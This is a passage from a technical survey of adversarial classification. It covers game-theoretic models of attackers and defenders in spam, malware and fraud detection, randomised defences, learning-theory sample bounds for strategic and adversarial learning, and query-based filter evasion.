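Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, reverse the order, so the attacker changes the attacks first and the defender retrains on what arrives. Their example is malware that sends spam from infected computers, with a detector that raises an alarm when a computer sends more than a certain number of emails a day. The attacker can send fewer emails, but an infection that sends almost none earns nothing. The defender can lower the threshold, but eventually flags too many innocent computers. The contest stops at a volume where the attacker would set off the alarm by sending more and lose profit by sending less.

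Brückner and Scheffer object that in this order attackers reveal their future data before the defender commits to a model, the opposite of what one expects from an attacker. The disagreement is partly about timescales. A mail provider that retrains daily can see a month-long spam campaign before responding to it, but retraining comes too late against an attack that needs to succeed only once.

Before the attacker moves, the defender in this model also chooses which features to measure. The game helps with this choice by predicting how useful a feature will be after attackers have adapted to it. Kantarcioglu and Xi's *Adversarial Data Mining* gives an example with three features, of which the defender can use one. Each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean among legitimate items is 1. The attacker can multiply the values by any factor. A missed attack brings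 the attacker a profit of 1, less a penalty for each unit of change.

| Feature | Mean among attacks | Penalty per unit of change | Error rate before the attacker adapts | Error rate at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| X₂ | 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| X₃ | 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The fourth column follows from the bell curves, and the last comes from Kantarcioglu and Xi. A defender who relied on test results would choose X₃, which is the worst of the three once attackers adapt. X₁ has the highest penalty for changes, but it separates the classes poorly even before attackers adapt. X₂ is the best choice, which a defender could not tell from its penalty or its initial error rate alone.

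No formula gives the equilibrium, even for normal distributions, so a program searches for it. It proposes a change to the attacks, retrains the classifier against the changed attacks and estimates the attacker's profit from simulated attacks. It then tries nearby changes, mostly keeping those that raise the profit.

### Why the defender mixes over thresholds

The malware example has a weakness. If the attacker knows that the alarm goes off at 50 emails, they send 49, and a defender who can respond would then move the threshold to 49. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, work out where such a contest leads when both sides choose at once and may randomise. Their game has five parameters:

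- a, the probability that a user is an attacker
- R(v), the attacker's reward from behaviour v
- c_d, the cost of detection to the attacker
- c_f, the cost of a false positive to the defender
- P(v), the probability that an honest user shows behaviour v

Both sides know all five. The utilities are

U_A = R(v) − c_d if the defender flags v, and R(v) otherwise

U_D = −U_A − [(1 − a)/a] · c_f · (share of honest users flagged)

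With n possible behaviours, there are 2ⁿ ways to decide which ones to flag. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only n + 1 of them, those that flag a behaviour v when its reward to the attacker, R(v), is at least some threshold t. At equilibrium, more rewarding behaviours must carry at least as high a risk of detection as less rewarding ones, since otherwise attackers would all switch to the more rewarding ones. The defender can produce any such pattern of risk by randomising over thresholds.

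A single fixed threshold generally isn't stable. Attackers gather just below it, so the defender gains by lowering it a step, and they move down too. Eventually the threshold flags so many honest users that the defender does better to raise it again. To stop this, the defender has to leave attackers with nothing to gain from moving up or down. If one behaviour brings a reward of 10 and the next brings 11, the extra risk of detection times c_d must equal 1. That fixes the probability of each threshold inside the range the defender uses:

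probability of threshold rᵢ = (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c_d

The attacker's mix must likewise leave the defender indifferent about flagging each behaviour. Let α(v) be the probability that an attacker chooses v. Flagging v catches attackers worth a · α(v) · c_d and costs (1 − a) · c_f · P(v) in false positives. Setting these equal gives

α(v) = [(1 − a)/a] · (c_f/c_d) · P(v)

Attackers thus imitate honest users, but only the more rewarding part of honest behaviour. Within that part, behaviours common among honest users are also common among attackers.

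In the paper's numerical example, a user accesses a server between 0 and 100 times, and each access is worth 1 to an attacker. Honest users average 20 accesses, and one user in five is an attacker. An attacker loses 120 if detected, and the defender loses 140 for each false positive. Under the paper's formulas, the defender chooses each threshold from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120 and flags nobody with the remaining probability, 43/120. A user with 30 accesses is flagged about 6 per cent of the time, and one with 100 accesses about 64 per cent. An attacker's expected net gain is 23 for any number of accesses from 23 to 100. With 100 accesses, for instance, they earn 100 and lose 120 × 77/120 = 77 on average.

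The defender lets a user with 100 accesses through a third of the time, but would lose almost nothing by always flagging such users, because honest users practically never reach that number. Attackers would avoid the highest numbers and still net 23 from lower ones. Randomising matters in the range where honest users and attackers overlap.

The model assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught, as when a malicious app earns money before the app store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues say the model doesn't describe a spam filter that blocks messages before anyone reads them. The model also assumes that the penalty for being caught is the same whatever the attacker did, which is wrong for tax fraud, where the fine grows with the amount evaded.

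They also used the game to estimate how much a new sensor would help. In a simulated network, measuring a second feature helped the defender most when attackers didn't know about it. Once they knew, most of the gain disappeared, though the defender still did better than with one feature.

### Choosing between classifiers at random

A defender can also train two classifiers and pick one at random for each input. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, analyse when this helps. Suppose the classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the defender uses the first with probability p. A targeted attacker crafts one input to evade one of the classifiers. It certainly succeeds if that classifier judges it, and it succeeds with probability 1 − Δ if the other one does. The attacker aims at whichever classifier the defender uses more often, so the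 attack succeeds with probability

1 − Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

The defender does best at p = 1/2, however accurate the two classifiers are, and the success rate is then 1 − Δ/2. The gain is small if both classifiers are good. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 2 per cent of inputs can disagree on at most 4 per cent, so at least 98 per cent of targeted attacks still succeed. Randomising helps more when the classifiers differ more, but then at least one of them must make more mistakes. Against indiscriminate attacks, such as bulk spam, Vorobeychik and Li find that the defender should usually use the more accurate classifier.

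Randomisation has a firmer theoretical basis in the zero-sum game of adversarial examples, where the attacker may shift each input by up to a fixed distance. Pinot and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, examine this game's pure equilibria, where neither side randomises. Such equilibria don't always exist. Meunier and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that, under mild assumptions, there are strategies arbitrarily close to an equilibrium if both sides may randomise.

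Their proof also implies that the order of moves no longer matters. The lowest error rate a randomising defender can guarantee against every attack equals the highest one an attacker can force without knowing the classifier. Commitment therefore gives the defender no advantage in this game, whereas it left the defender 0.3 better off in the two-setting example. It gives no advantage in the threshold game either, because for any given policy there, the defender loses exactly one unit for each unit the attacker gains, so the attacker's best response is always the defender's worst case.

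A defender who knows that a good mix of classifiers exists still has to find it. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) treats this search as a minimax problem over probability distributions on all possible classifiers. The problem has infinitely many dimensions, and the paper works with a regularised version.

### Attackers who try again

Most of these games give the attacker one attempt. In practice, an attacker who fails can often resend the same input, and the defence's random choice may be different the next time. If a filter blocks a message at random half the time, the probability that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 99.9 per cent.

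Retries weaken the defence in the two-setting example but don't defeat it, because each failure costs the attacker 2. If the filter is strict half the time, an attacker who repeats the strong attack until it works fails once on average and nets 10 − 2 = 8, while the mild attack yields 4. If the filter is strict with probability s, the expected number of failures is s/(1 − s), so the strong attack stops being worthwhile when 10 − 2s/(1 − s) falls to 4, at s = 3/4. The defender therefore has to be strict three quarters of the time, which raises the loss with commitment from 5.5 to 6.25, still below the 7 from a filter that is always strict. If failure cost nothing, the attacker would keep trying against any filter that was sometimes lax.

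A defender can also make the random choice once per account or per day instead of once per attempt, so that resending a message gets the same answer. The attacker then needs a new account or has to wait before trying again, and this burden works like a fine.

Attackers can also learn from repeated answers. Vorobeychik and Li show that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker can efficiently learn to copy it from its decisions. Randomisation limits how accurate that copy can be. Even with unlimited observations, the best single copy still disagrees with a two-classifier defence at a rate of Δ · min(p, 1 − p). With the two 2 per cent classifiers, this is at most 2 per cent. In experiments on the Enron emails, random switching made copying harder when the defender had little training data, but the benefit faded as the data grew and the two classifiers became more alike.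 An attacker who knows both classifiers can also look for an input that fools both, which works whatever the probabilities are.

### Several equilibria and imperfect players

If a game has several equilibria, finding one may not help much in predicting the outcome. This matters less in the threshold game, where the defender's expected utility is the same in every equilibrium. In the game where the attacker moves first, the attacker's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but the defender's may differ. Kantarcioglu and Xi therefore recommend repeating the search and looking at the defender's best and worst results. Brückner and Scheffer have the defender plan for whichever of the attacker's equally good responses is worst for the defender, so their method doesn't need a unique equilibrium.

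Players may also fail to find an equilibrium or not look for one. Dritsoula and colleagues reply that people can arrive at equilibrium frequencies without calculating them, and cite studies in which athletes randomise in about the right proportions. That may describe spammers who send thousands of messages and watch which get through, but it is less convincing for someone who attacks once.

A defender can limit the loss from attackers who don't behave as predicted. In the two-setting example, a half-and-half filter loses 6.5 to an attacker who always goes strong, though that attacker would earn just as much from the mild attack. If the defender is strict 60 per cent of the time instead, it loses 10 − 7 × 0.6 = 5.8 to a strong attack and 4 + 3 × 0.6 = 5.8 to a mild one. The loss is then 5.8 whatever the attacker does, which is 0.3 more than the defender could achieve by commitment against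 a rational attacker. In the threshold game the defender gives up nothing for this protection, because its equilibrium mix already gives the best possible guarantee against every attacker, including a script that never adapts. A defender who recognises such a script can do better by blocking its pattern directly and keeping the random thresholds for everyone else.

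## Learning on both sides: samples for the defender, queries for the attacker

In the threshold game, both players knew everything they needed, including how often honest users behave in each way, and Dalvi and colleagues' spammer knew the filter exactly. In practice, the defender has only a sample of past inputs and the attacker has only the system's answers. Researchers use learning theory to work out how many examples or answers are enough.

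### What a finite sample guarantees

A test set measures the error rate of one finished classifier. Learning theory also covers the earlier step, where an algorithm picks a classifier from a class of candidates because it did well on the training data. Some candidates do well by luck, and the theory bounds how large the effect of luck can be.

Suppose a defender has 1,000 candidates, at least one of them perfect, and picks any that makes no mistakes on n training examples. A candidate with a true error rate above 5 per cent gets n independent examples right with a probability below 0.95ⁿ. The probability that at least one such candidate does so is below 1,000 × 0.95ⁿ, which falls under 1 per cent at n = 225. So with 225 examples the defender can be 99 per cent sure that the chosen candidate's error rate is at most 5 per cent, whatever source the examples come from.

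This is an instance of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, finds, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose error rate is within ε of the best in the class. The number of examples it needs is the sample complexity. Here δ is 1 per cent and ε is 5 per cent.

We can't count the candidates in an infinite class, such as all possible cut-offs on a scale, but we can count the ways they divide a sample. Cut-offs can divide 100 people with different scores in only 101 of the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable ways. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this limit as the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1, because they can accept or reject any single person but can't accept the lower of two scores and reject the higher. Linear classifiers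 with n features have a VC dimension of n + 1.

For a class with VC dimension d, the best possible sample sizes in ordinary learning are, up to constant factors,

(d + log(1/δ))/ε if some classifier in the class is perfect

(d + log(1/δ))/ε² if none is

as Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) explain in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*.

If inputs move after the defender has fixed the classifier, the training data still record where they start, but the classifier's errors depend on where they end up. Bounding the number of samples the defender needs then requires counting the patterns of decisions possible after the inputs move, and there may be far more or far fewer of these than before.

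### A cut-off on a line

Suppose people whose initial score is 5 or more are qualified for a loan. Anyone can raise their score at a cost of 1 per point without becoming better qualified, and acceptance is worth 2 to them. If the defender sets the cut-off at 5, everyone who starts at 3 or above gets in, including unqualified people who start between 3 and 5. If the defender moves the cut-off to 7, only people who start at 5 or above get in. Every decision is then correct, but qualified people who start between 5 and 7 now have to spend up to 2 each to raise their scores.

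Now suppose an attacker with the same budget per person wants to cause errors and can push scores either way. With a cut-off of 5, the attacker can raise people between 3 and 5 above it and lower people between 5 and 7 below it, so it can cause an error for anyone between 3 and 7. A cut-off of 7 doesn't help, because everyone between 5 and 9 can then end up below it.

Spam filtering lies between these cases because most senders of legitimate mail don't adapt to the filter. If only unqualified people raise their scores, a cut-off of 5 wrongly accepts those with true scores between 3 and 5, and a cut-off of 7 wrongly rejects those with true scores between 5 and 7. Cut-offs in between produce both kinds of error. The table gives the lowest error rate the defender can achieve if true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10.

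| Who moves | Best cut-off | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, to get accepted | 7 | 0% |
| Only unqualified people, to get accepted | anywhere from 5 to 7 | 20% |
| Everyone, pushed by an attacker who wants errors | anywhere from 3 to 7 | 40% |

No score moves by more than 2 points in any row, so the differences between rows come from what the people changing their scores want. A defender who follows the advice to assume the worst possible attacker plans for the last row, and so has no reason to prefer a cut-off of 7 to one of 5. But if everyone just wants a loan, choosing 5 gets a fifth of the decisions wrong, when 7 would have gotten them all right.

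### When everyone wants to be accepted

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) analyses the case in the first row for inputs with any number of features. The defender publishes a classifier f, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features x then acts as the attacker and presents the features y that maximise f(y) − c(x, y), where c is the cost of the change. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, as in the loan example. People don't change their features if the benefit would only equal the cost, so someone who starts at exactly 5 would not get the loan, but this matters only if many people have that score.

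Their main result concerns costs of the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

which they call separable. Roughly, c₂(y) is the price of looking like y, and c₁(x) is the part of it that a person at x has already paid. Their example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because studies have found that this number predicts success. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

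A person who wants to get in will aim for the cheapest set of features that the classifier accepts. Person x therefore gets in exactly when

c₁(x) > (lowest c₂(y) among accepted y) − 2

Two classifiers accept the same people if the lowest c₂ among the features they accept is the same, even if they differ elsewhere. The defender therefore loses nothing by considering only cut-offs on c₂. The algorithm simulates everyone's moves for each useful cut-off and keeps the cut-off that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

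This works even if the true rule for who is qualified is too complicated to learn, but only because gaming removes most of the distinctions a classifier could otherwise draw. People with the same c₁ get the same decision, however else they differ. If the qualified and the unqualified differ only in things that cost nothing to fake, even the best cut-off will be poor, and the defender is guaranteed only to get close to it.

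The published bound is also loose. According to it, the defender would need about 400,000 examples to come within 10 percentage points of the best cut-off with 95 per cent confidence, which seems far more than finding a single number should require. The bound is useful because it shows that the number of examples needed grows slowly as the defender seeks more accuracy or confidence.

Not all costs are separable. Hardt and colleagues extend the algorithm to costs that are the minimum of several separable ones, as when a person can choose the cheapest of several ways to cheat, but the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of ways. For general costs, they prove that even finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard. This holds even if the costs behave like ordinary distances and the defender knows the correct label of every person in the population, so more data would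 not help. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a population of applicants so that a nearly optimal classifier would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution.

A defender might settle for a classifier that no small change can improve. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even such a local optimum unless P = PLS. Few researchers expect P = PLS, which would mean that every problem in PLS, a large family of searches for local optima, can be solved in polynomial time.

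### When the attacker wants errors

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, studied an attacker who can replace each input x with anything in a set of nearby inputs and picks one that the classifier gets wrong. They replace each classifier with a version that has a third output, "always wrong", for every input close enough to the boundary for the attacker to push it across. Ordinary learning theory then applies to these altered classifiers. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled inputs on which they can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. If it equals d, the required sample grows at most in proportion to

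[d · log(d/ε) + log(1/δ)]/ε²

For linear classifiers with n features and an attacker who can move every input by up to the same distance, the adversarial VC dimension is still n + 1. The attacker succeeds on an input if its distance to the boundary, counted as negative when the classifier already gets it wrong, is no greater than the distance they can move it. With the right scaling, these signed distances depend linearly on the classifier's n weights and its threshold. Subtracting the attacker's reach from all of them gives the classifier no extra freedom to produce different patterns of errors. In the loan example, then, the attacker raises the lowest achievable error rate from 0 to 40 per cent without increasing the amount of data needed to find the best cut-off.

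With other classes, the attacker can make learning much harder. Consider a grid on which each classifier flags exactly one cell as malicious. The VC dimension is 1, since no classifier flags two cells. Suppose the attacker can move an input by one cell in any direction, including diagonally, and take two harmless inputs at (−1, 1) and (1, −1):

| Flagged cell | Error on (−1, 1) | Error on (1, −1) |
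|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | yes |
| (0, 1) | yes | no |
| (1, 0) | no | yes |
| (1, 1) | no | no |

All four patterns occur, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 2. On an n-dimensional grid, the same construction gives an adversarial VC dimension of at least n, while the ordinary VC dimension is still 1.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that there are classes with a VC dimension of 1 that no proper learner can learn under attack, however many examples it gets. A proper learner has to choose a classifier from the class, whereas an improper learner may build one outside it, such as a majority vote. In ordinary learning, proper learners do nearly as well as any others.

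To see why, imagine 300 harmless inputs, far enough apart that the attacker can't turn one into another. Each classifier has flaws near 100 of them, where a flaw is an altered input that the classifier wrongly flags, and no two classifiers share a flaw. Real traffic uses only 200 of the inputs, and one classifier in the class has no flaws near those. A training set of 100 examples contains at most half of the inputs in use. The learner can pick a classifier with no flaws near these examples, but the classifier's 100 flaws must then lie near the other inputs, and the training set doesn't show which of those are in use. On average, about 50 of the flaws will lie near inputs in use, so the attacker can cause an error on a quarter of real traffic. More examples would solve this problem, but the full proof combines such problems of every size into one class.

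An improper learner can take a majority vote of any three classifiers. No two of them share a flaw, so at most one is wrong about any altered input, and the majority is right. Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class with a finite VC dimension, whatever the attacker's set of allowed changes. But their bound on the number of examples needed could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

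Two papers in 2026 removed that exponential dependence. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) proved that the required sample grows only linearly with the VC dimension when some classifier in the class withstands every attack. Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same result and also covered the case where no classifier does. Up to constant factors, learning to withstand an attacker requires no more examples than learning without one.

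Their method keeps each training example with probability 1/2, finds the classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack on the examples kept, and repeats this for every possible subset. The final classifier is a majority vote. The proof, for the case where some classifier withstands every attack, leaves out one training example at a time and asks how often the vote of the rest gets it wrong:

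1. Suppose this happens for q of the examples. For each one, there is an altered version that fools at least half of the classifiers trained without that example.
2. A classifier trained with the example never makes that error. If a classifier makes r of these errors, its subset must therefore lack r particular examples, and only a fraction 2⁻ʳ of all subsets do.
3. At least a sixteenth of the subsets produce classifiers that make q/5 or more of the errors. But a class with VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of error patterns, so some pattern with at least q/5 errors must be common.
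4. Steps 2 and 3 are compatible only if q is at most 60d.

The limit of 60d doesn't grow with the number of examples. If the VC dimension d is 10 and there are 60,000 examples, at most 600 of them, or 1 per cent, can be misclassified when left out.

The heavy computation is harder to avoid. Training on every subset and taking a vote is impossible in practice, but a random selection of subsets is enough. Montasser proved that for some classes of VC dimension d, a learner that relies on such training runs needs at least 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 of them, which is about 2.1 million for d = 20. With fewer, its error rate under attack has at least a one-in-three chance of exceeding 20 per cent, no matter how many examples it has. Ordinary learning needs only three runs. For linear classifiers, the number of robust runs grows only in proportion to d.

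The equal sample sizes also apply only to the hardest data sources. Montasser and colleagues cite a case with inputs in two Gaussian clusters in n dimensions. A fixed number of examples is enough for any n without an attacker, but the number needed grows almost as fast as √n when there is one. This is consistent with the equal sample sizes because ordinary learning is unusually easy on these clusters.

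### One definition for both cases

Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, brought the loan applicant and the attacker who wants errors into one model. Each person has features x, a correct label y and a number r, which states how much they value acceptance. They present the features z that maximise

r · [1 if the classifier accepts z, otherwise 0] − c(z; x)

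where c(z; x) is the cost of presenting z instead of x. If r is negative, the person prefers rejection. Sundaram and colleagues give the example of early rules for COVID-19 testing. People with paid leave wanted a test, while some people without it feared losing income and preferred not to qualify. In the loan example, everyone has r = 2. For the attacker who wants errors, unqualified people have r = 2 and qualified people have r = −2.

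The strategic VC dimension is the largest number of people on whom the class can produce every pattern of decisions after each person has made their best move. If it equals d, a sample of size proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to learn, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose error is within ε of the best in the class. The proof treats r as one more feature, which turns the problem into ordinary learning with an altered class.

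If the only possible values are r and −r, the strategic VC dimension equals Cullina and colleagues' adversarial VC dimension. If costs are separable and nobody is indifferent, it is at most 2 for any hypothesis class, which matches Hardt and colleagues' finding that the defender needs only a cut-off. But when some people have strong preferences and others weak ones, the strategic dimension can be arbitrarily large even if the ordinary and adversarial dimensions are both 1, because people with different stakes respond differently to the same classifier.

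Limiting how many others each person can imitate also keeps the dimension down. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that with a limit of k, the dimension is at most about log k times the ordinary VC dimension. Without a limit, the dimension can be arbitrarily larger, but *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) uses the result of Montasser and colleagues to show that every class with a finite VC dimension still has an improper learner.

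Sundaram and colleagues also worked out how hard it is to find a linear classifier that makes no errors after everyone has moved, when one exists:

| Cost of a given change | Preferences | Strategic VC dimension with n features | Finding the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | Unqualified people want acceptance at least as much as qualified people do | at most n + 1 | polynomial time |
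| Same for everyone | Any | at most n + 1 | NP-hard |
| Differs between people | Unqualified people never want rejection, and qualified people never want acceptance | can be infinite | polynomial time |
| Differs between people | Unqualified people want acceptance at least as much as qualified people do | can be infinite | NP-hard |

The infinite values arise even with two features. Suppose many people start at almost the same point but differ in which directions they can move easily. These differences can be arranged so that every group of them has a direction in which only its members can move easily. A line placed in that direction accepts only those members.

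A worst-case attacker makes the defender's computation easier. In the first row, a perfect classifier has to score every qualified person above every unqualified one before anyone moves. The defender can stretch the scores away from a point between the two groups without changing any decision, which turns the search for a classifier into a problem that standard software solves quickly. If qualified people want acceptance more than unqualified people do, some may start with lower scores than unqualified people and overtake them by moving further, so stretching the scores can change the decisions.

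Yet such preferences can make good decisions easier to achieve. In the loan example, if acceptance is worth 3 to qualified people and 1 to unqualified people, any cut-off from 6 to 8 gives perfect decisions. With many features, a perfect classifier may exist in such cases but take too long to find. The hardness result covers only directly minimising errors on the training data, and Sundaram and colleagues leave open whether some other method is faster.

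### The attacker as learner

Just as the defender learns about inputs from a sample, the attacker can learn about the classifier by querying it. Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs. The attacker has a preferred input, knows the cost of each departure from it, and starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it lets through. In each query, the attacker submits any input and sees whether it passes. A class of classifiers is k-learnable in this sense if the attacker can always use polynomially many queries to find an input that passes and costs at most k times the minimum.

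This task differs from PAC learning in two ways that help the attacker. The attacker needs to find only one low-cost way across the decision boundary, rather than learn the whole boundary. The attacker also chooses the queries, so they don't need samples from the distribution of ordinary inputs.

For linear classifiers with continuous features and a fixed cost per unit of change, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. Suppose a fraud detector adds 3 points of suspicion for each unit of one feature and 1 point for each unit of another, and the attacker has to remove 6 points. If changing the first feature costs 1 per unit and changing the second costs 0.25, removing the points costs 2 with the first or 1.50 with the second. Mixing the two would cost more than using the second alone, so the attacker needs to change only the feature with the highest weight per unit of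 cost.

The attacker doesn't know the weights, but can find how far each feature has to move, with the others held fixed, to change the answer. They start with one value that fails and one that passes, then repeatedly query the midpoint and keep the half in which the answer changes. Ten queries per feature narrow the gap about a thousandfold, so 100 features take roughly 1,000 queries.

Yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a word, don't allow this, because the attacker can't change them gradually. But if all changes count equally, Lowd and Meek show that an attacker can still succeed with fewer than twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from an input that passes, then keeps undoing unneeded changes or replacing two changes with one new one until neither works.

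Suppose a spam message has to lose 3 points and gets through with four added words worth 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, though the attacker doesn't know these values. The message still passes without the last word, so the attacker drops it. Dropping any of the other three gets the message blocked. The attacker then tries replacing pairs of words with a single new word, and finds one worth 2 that can replace the two 1-point words. This leaves two added words, the minimum if no single word is worth at least 3.

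Once neither step works, every unused word is worth less than any two of the attacker's words together. The smallest possible disguise must therefore contain more than half as many words as the attacker's.

A polynomial number of queries can still be large. With 50 added words and 1,000 candidates, trying each candidate as a replacement for each pair of added words takes about 1.2 million queries. Lowd and Meek tested the method on two kinds of linear spam filter, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with more than 250,000 features. They judged the number of queries reasonable, partly because an attacker can send many at once. The disguises had close to the minimum cost. Attackers who tried only 1,000 English words did almost as well as those who tried 23,000, so they needed to know little about the filter's features.

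An attacker may also want to copy the whole classifier. Vorobeychik and Li proved that an attacker can efficiently copy any classifier that a defender can learn efficiently. In their short proof, the attacker collects ordinary inputs, labels each one with the defender's decision and runs the defender's own learning algorithm on the result. The defender's classifier fits these labels perfectly and belongs to the class the algorithm can learn, so with enough data the algorithm is guaranteed to produce a copy as accurate as the attacker wants.

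The attacker's task is often easier than the defender's. If no classifier in the class perfectly separates spam from legitimate mail, the defender's sample has to grow with 1/ε². The attacker's target is in the class, so the attacker's sample has to grow only with 1/ε. Ignoring constants, the defender needs a hundred times as many samples at ε = 1 per cent. For linear classifiers, the attacker's computation is also easier. Sundaram and colleagues note that finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general but easy if a perfect one exists, as it always does for the attacker.

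The theorem assumes that the attacker knows which class of classifiers the defender uses and can observe decisions on typical inputs. It guarantees accuracy only on average, so a copy that agrees with a filter on 99 per cent of ordinary mail may be wrong about the unusual message the attacker wants to send. An attacker can also find an evasion that changes the message little more than necessary without being able to make a good copy. Vorobeychik and Li cite a proof that such evasions can be found efficiently for every classifier whose blocked or accepted region is convex, although some of these classifiers are hard to copy.

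Hardt and colleagues argue against relying on secrecy, partly because an attacker could learn a classifier from its decisions. These results support that view for simple filters, but they don't show how much an attacker would pay for the queries or how likely the queries would be to be detected.

### Where the guarantees stop

The defender's guarantees allow the attacker to alter inputs, but they assume that the original inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. An error rate of 1 per cent under attack means that the attacker can alter 1 per cent of those inputs so that the classifier gets them wrong. An attacker who finds one such input can send it repeatedly. The guarantee therefore suits loan applicants, who each apply once, better than it suits a spammer, who can choose which message to start from.

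The defender also has to know the possible manipulations. The learners from Montasser and from Hanneke and Shaeiri work for any set of manipulations, but they need the correct set for training. Hardt and colleagues assume that the defender knows the cost function. In Sundaram and colleagues' model, each training example even includes how much the person values acceptance, which past data rarely show. All of these models assume that nobody has tampered with the training data.

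In the loan example, a mistake about these values leads to wrong decisions. A defender who chooses a cut-off of 7 because acceptance seems to be worth 2 will accept unqualified people with true scores between 4 and 5 if it is really worth 3. If it is worth only 1, qualified people with true scores between 5 and 6 won't raise their scores to the cut-off, and the defender will reject them. Collecting more examples of true scores and correct labels doesn't correct either mistake, because neither shows how much people will raise their scores to be accepted.

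Hardt and colleagues used review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, to test how much such mistakes matter. Their classifier still beat a standard one when its assumed costs were only roughly right and when there was more or less gaming than the model predicted, as long as there was at least a small amount of gaming. But the researchers simulated the gaming, so the test covers only the modelling errors they thought of.

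Learning the possible manipulations from data is difficult. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* considers a defender who doesn't know who can imitate whom. It shows that choosing whatever fits the training data best doesn't work, because the data don't give an unbiased estimate of the error under each possibility. Montasser describes a more favourable case, in which the defender has an attack procedure that finds a successful manipulation whenever one exists. The 2026 result reduces the number of calls needed to this procedure from exponential to polynomial in the VC dimension and a related measure of the class. However, real attack procedures can miss manipulations, and the defender's procedure has to search the same set of changes that real attackers will use.

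Another approach lets the classifier decline to answer. Montasser cites work in which the defender has labelled examples from the original source and unlabelled examples of the inputs that arrive later, which may come from anywhere. The classifier can then keep its error rate low on the new inputs while seldom declining to answer on ordinary ones. The defender doesn't need to list the manipulations in advance, but does have to collect some of the attacker's inputs first. If those inputs look nothing like ordinary ones, the classifier may decline to answer on most of them.

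## Modelling what the attacker wants

The attacker's goals affect both the lowest error rate a defender can reach, as in the loan example, and how much data the defender needs, as Sundaram and colleagues showed with the strategic VC dimension. Most research on protecting neural networks assumes that the attacker wants errors of any kind. A defender who knows more about the attacker's goals can plan for a narrower set of them, or give each possible goal a probability.

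### An opponent who gains from every error

Let x be an image, y its correct label and f the classifier. The attacker can add any alteration δ from a permitted set Δ, which might allow each pixel to change by up to 3 per cent of its range. Adversarial training looks for the f that minimises

average over (x, y) of [max over δ in Δ of ℓ(y, f(x + δ))]

where ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The defender chooses f to make this number small, and an imagined attacker chooses each δ to make it large. Whatever one side gains the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. The attacker gains as much from turning "cat" into "dog" as from turning "cat" into "truck".

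Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, give the attacker a utility u(y, y′) for each combination of a true label y and a predicted label y′. With K labels, these utilities form a matrix with K rows and K columns. One of their examples is a second-hand marketplace where a classifier grades items from photographs. A seller can alter the photograph, and gains only if the grade goes up:

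| True grade | Graded poor | Graded fair | Graded good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Fair** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Good** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who wants any error would have a 1 in every off-diagonal cell. Adversarial training assumes this kind of attacker, so it also protects against attacks that make good items look poor, which no seller would attempt with their own goods.

### Training against a set of possible goals

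A defender who doesn't know the attacker's matrix can list the plausible ones. Ehrenberg and colleagues call this list U the incentive uncertainty set. Let δ_u be the alteration that an attacker with utility u would choose. The defender then looks for the f that minimises

max over u in U of [average over (x, y) of ℓ(y, f(x + δ_u))]

This is the error rate against whichever attacker in the set does the most damage.

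If U contains every matrix with entries between 0 and 1, it includes an attacker who gains 1 from every error and so causes an error whenever a permitted alteration can. No other attacker does more damage, so the formula reduces to adversarial training. If U contains only the matrix of zeros, the attacker has nothing to gain and leaves the inputs alone, so the formula reduces to ordinary training. For any set in between, the lowest achievable error rate lies between the rates for these two cases, because adding attackers to the set can raise the maximum but never lower it.

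A defender can search even a huge set of possible matrices quickly. If the attacker has one target label for each of ten true labels, there are 9¹⁰ matrices, or about 3.5 billion. But only the "dog" row matters for a photograph of a dog, so the defender only has to try nine targets. Some sets need only one matrix. For example, an attacker who gains from every swap between animals and vehicles does at least as much damage as one who gains from only some of those swaps.

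### What a wrong guess costs

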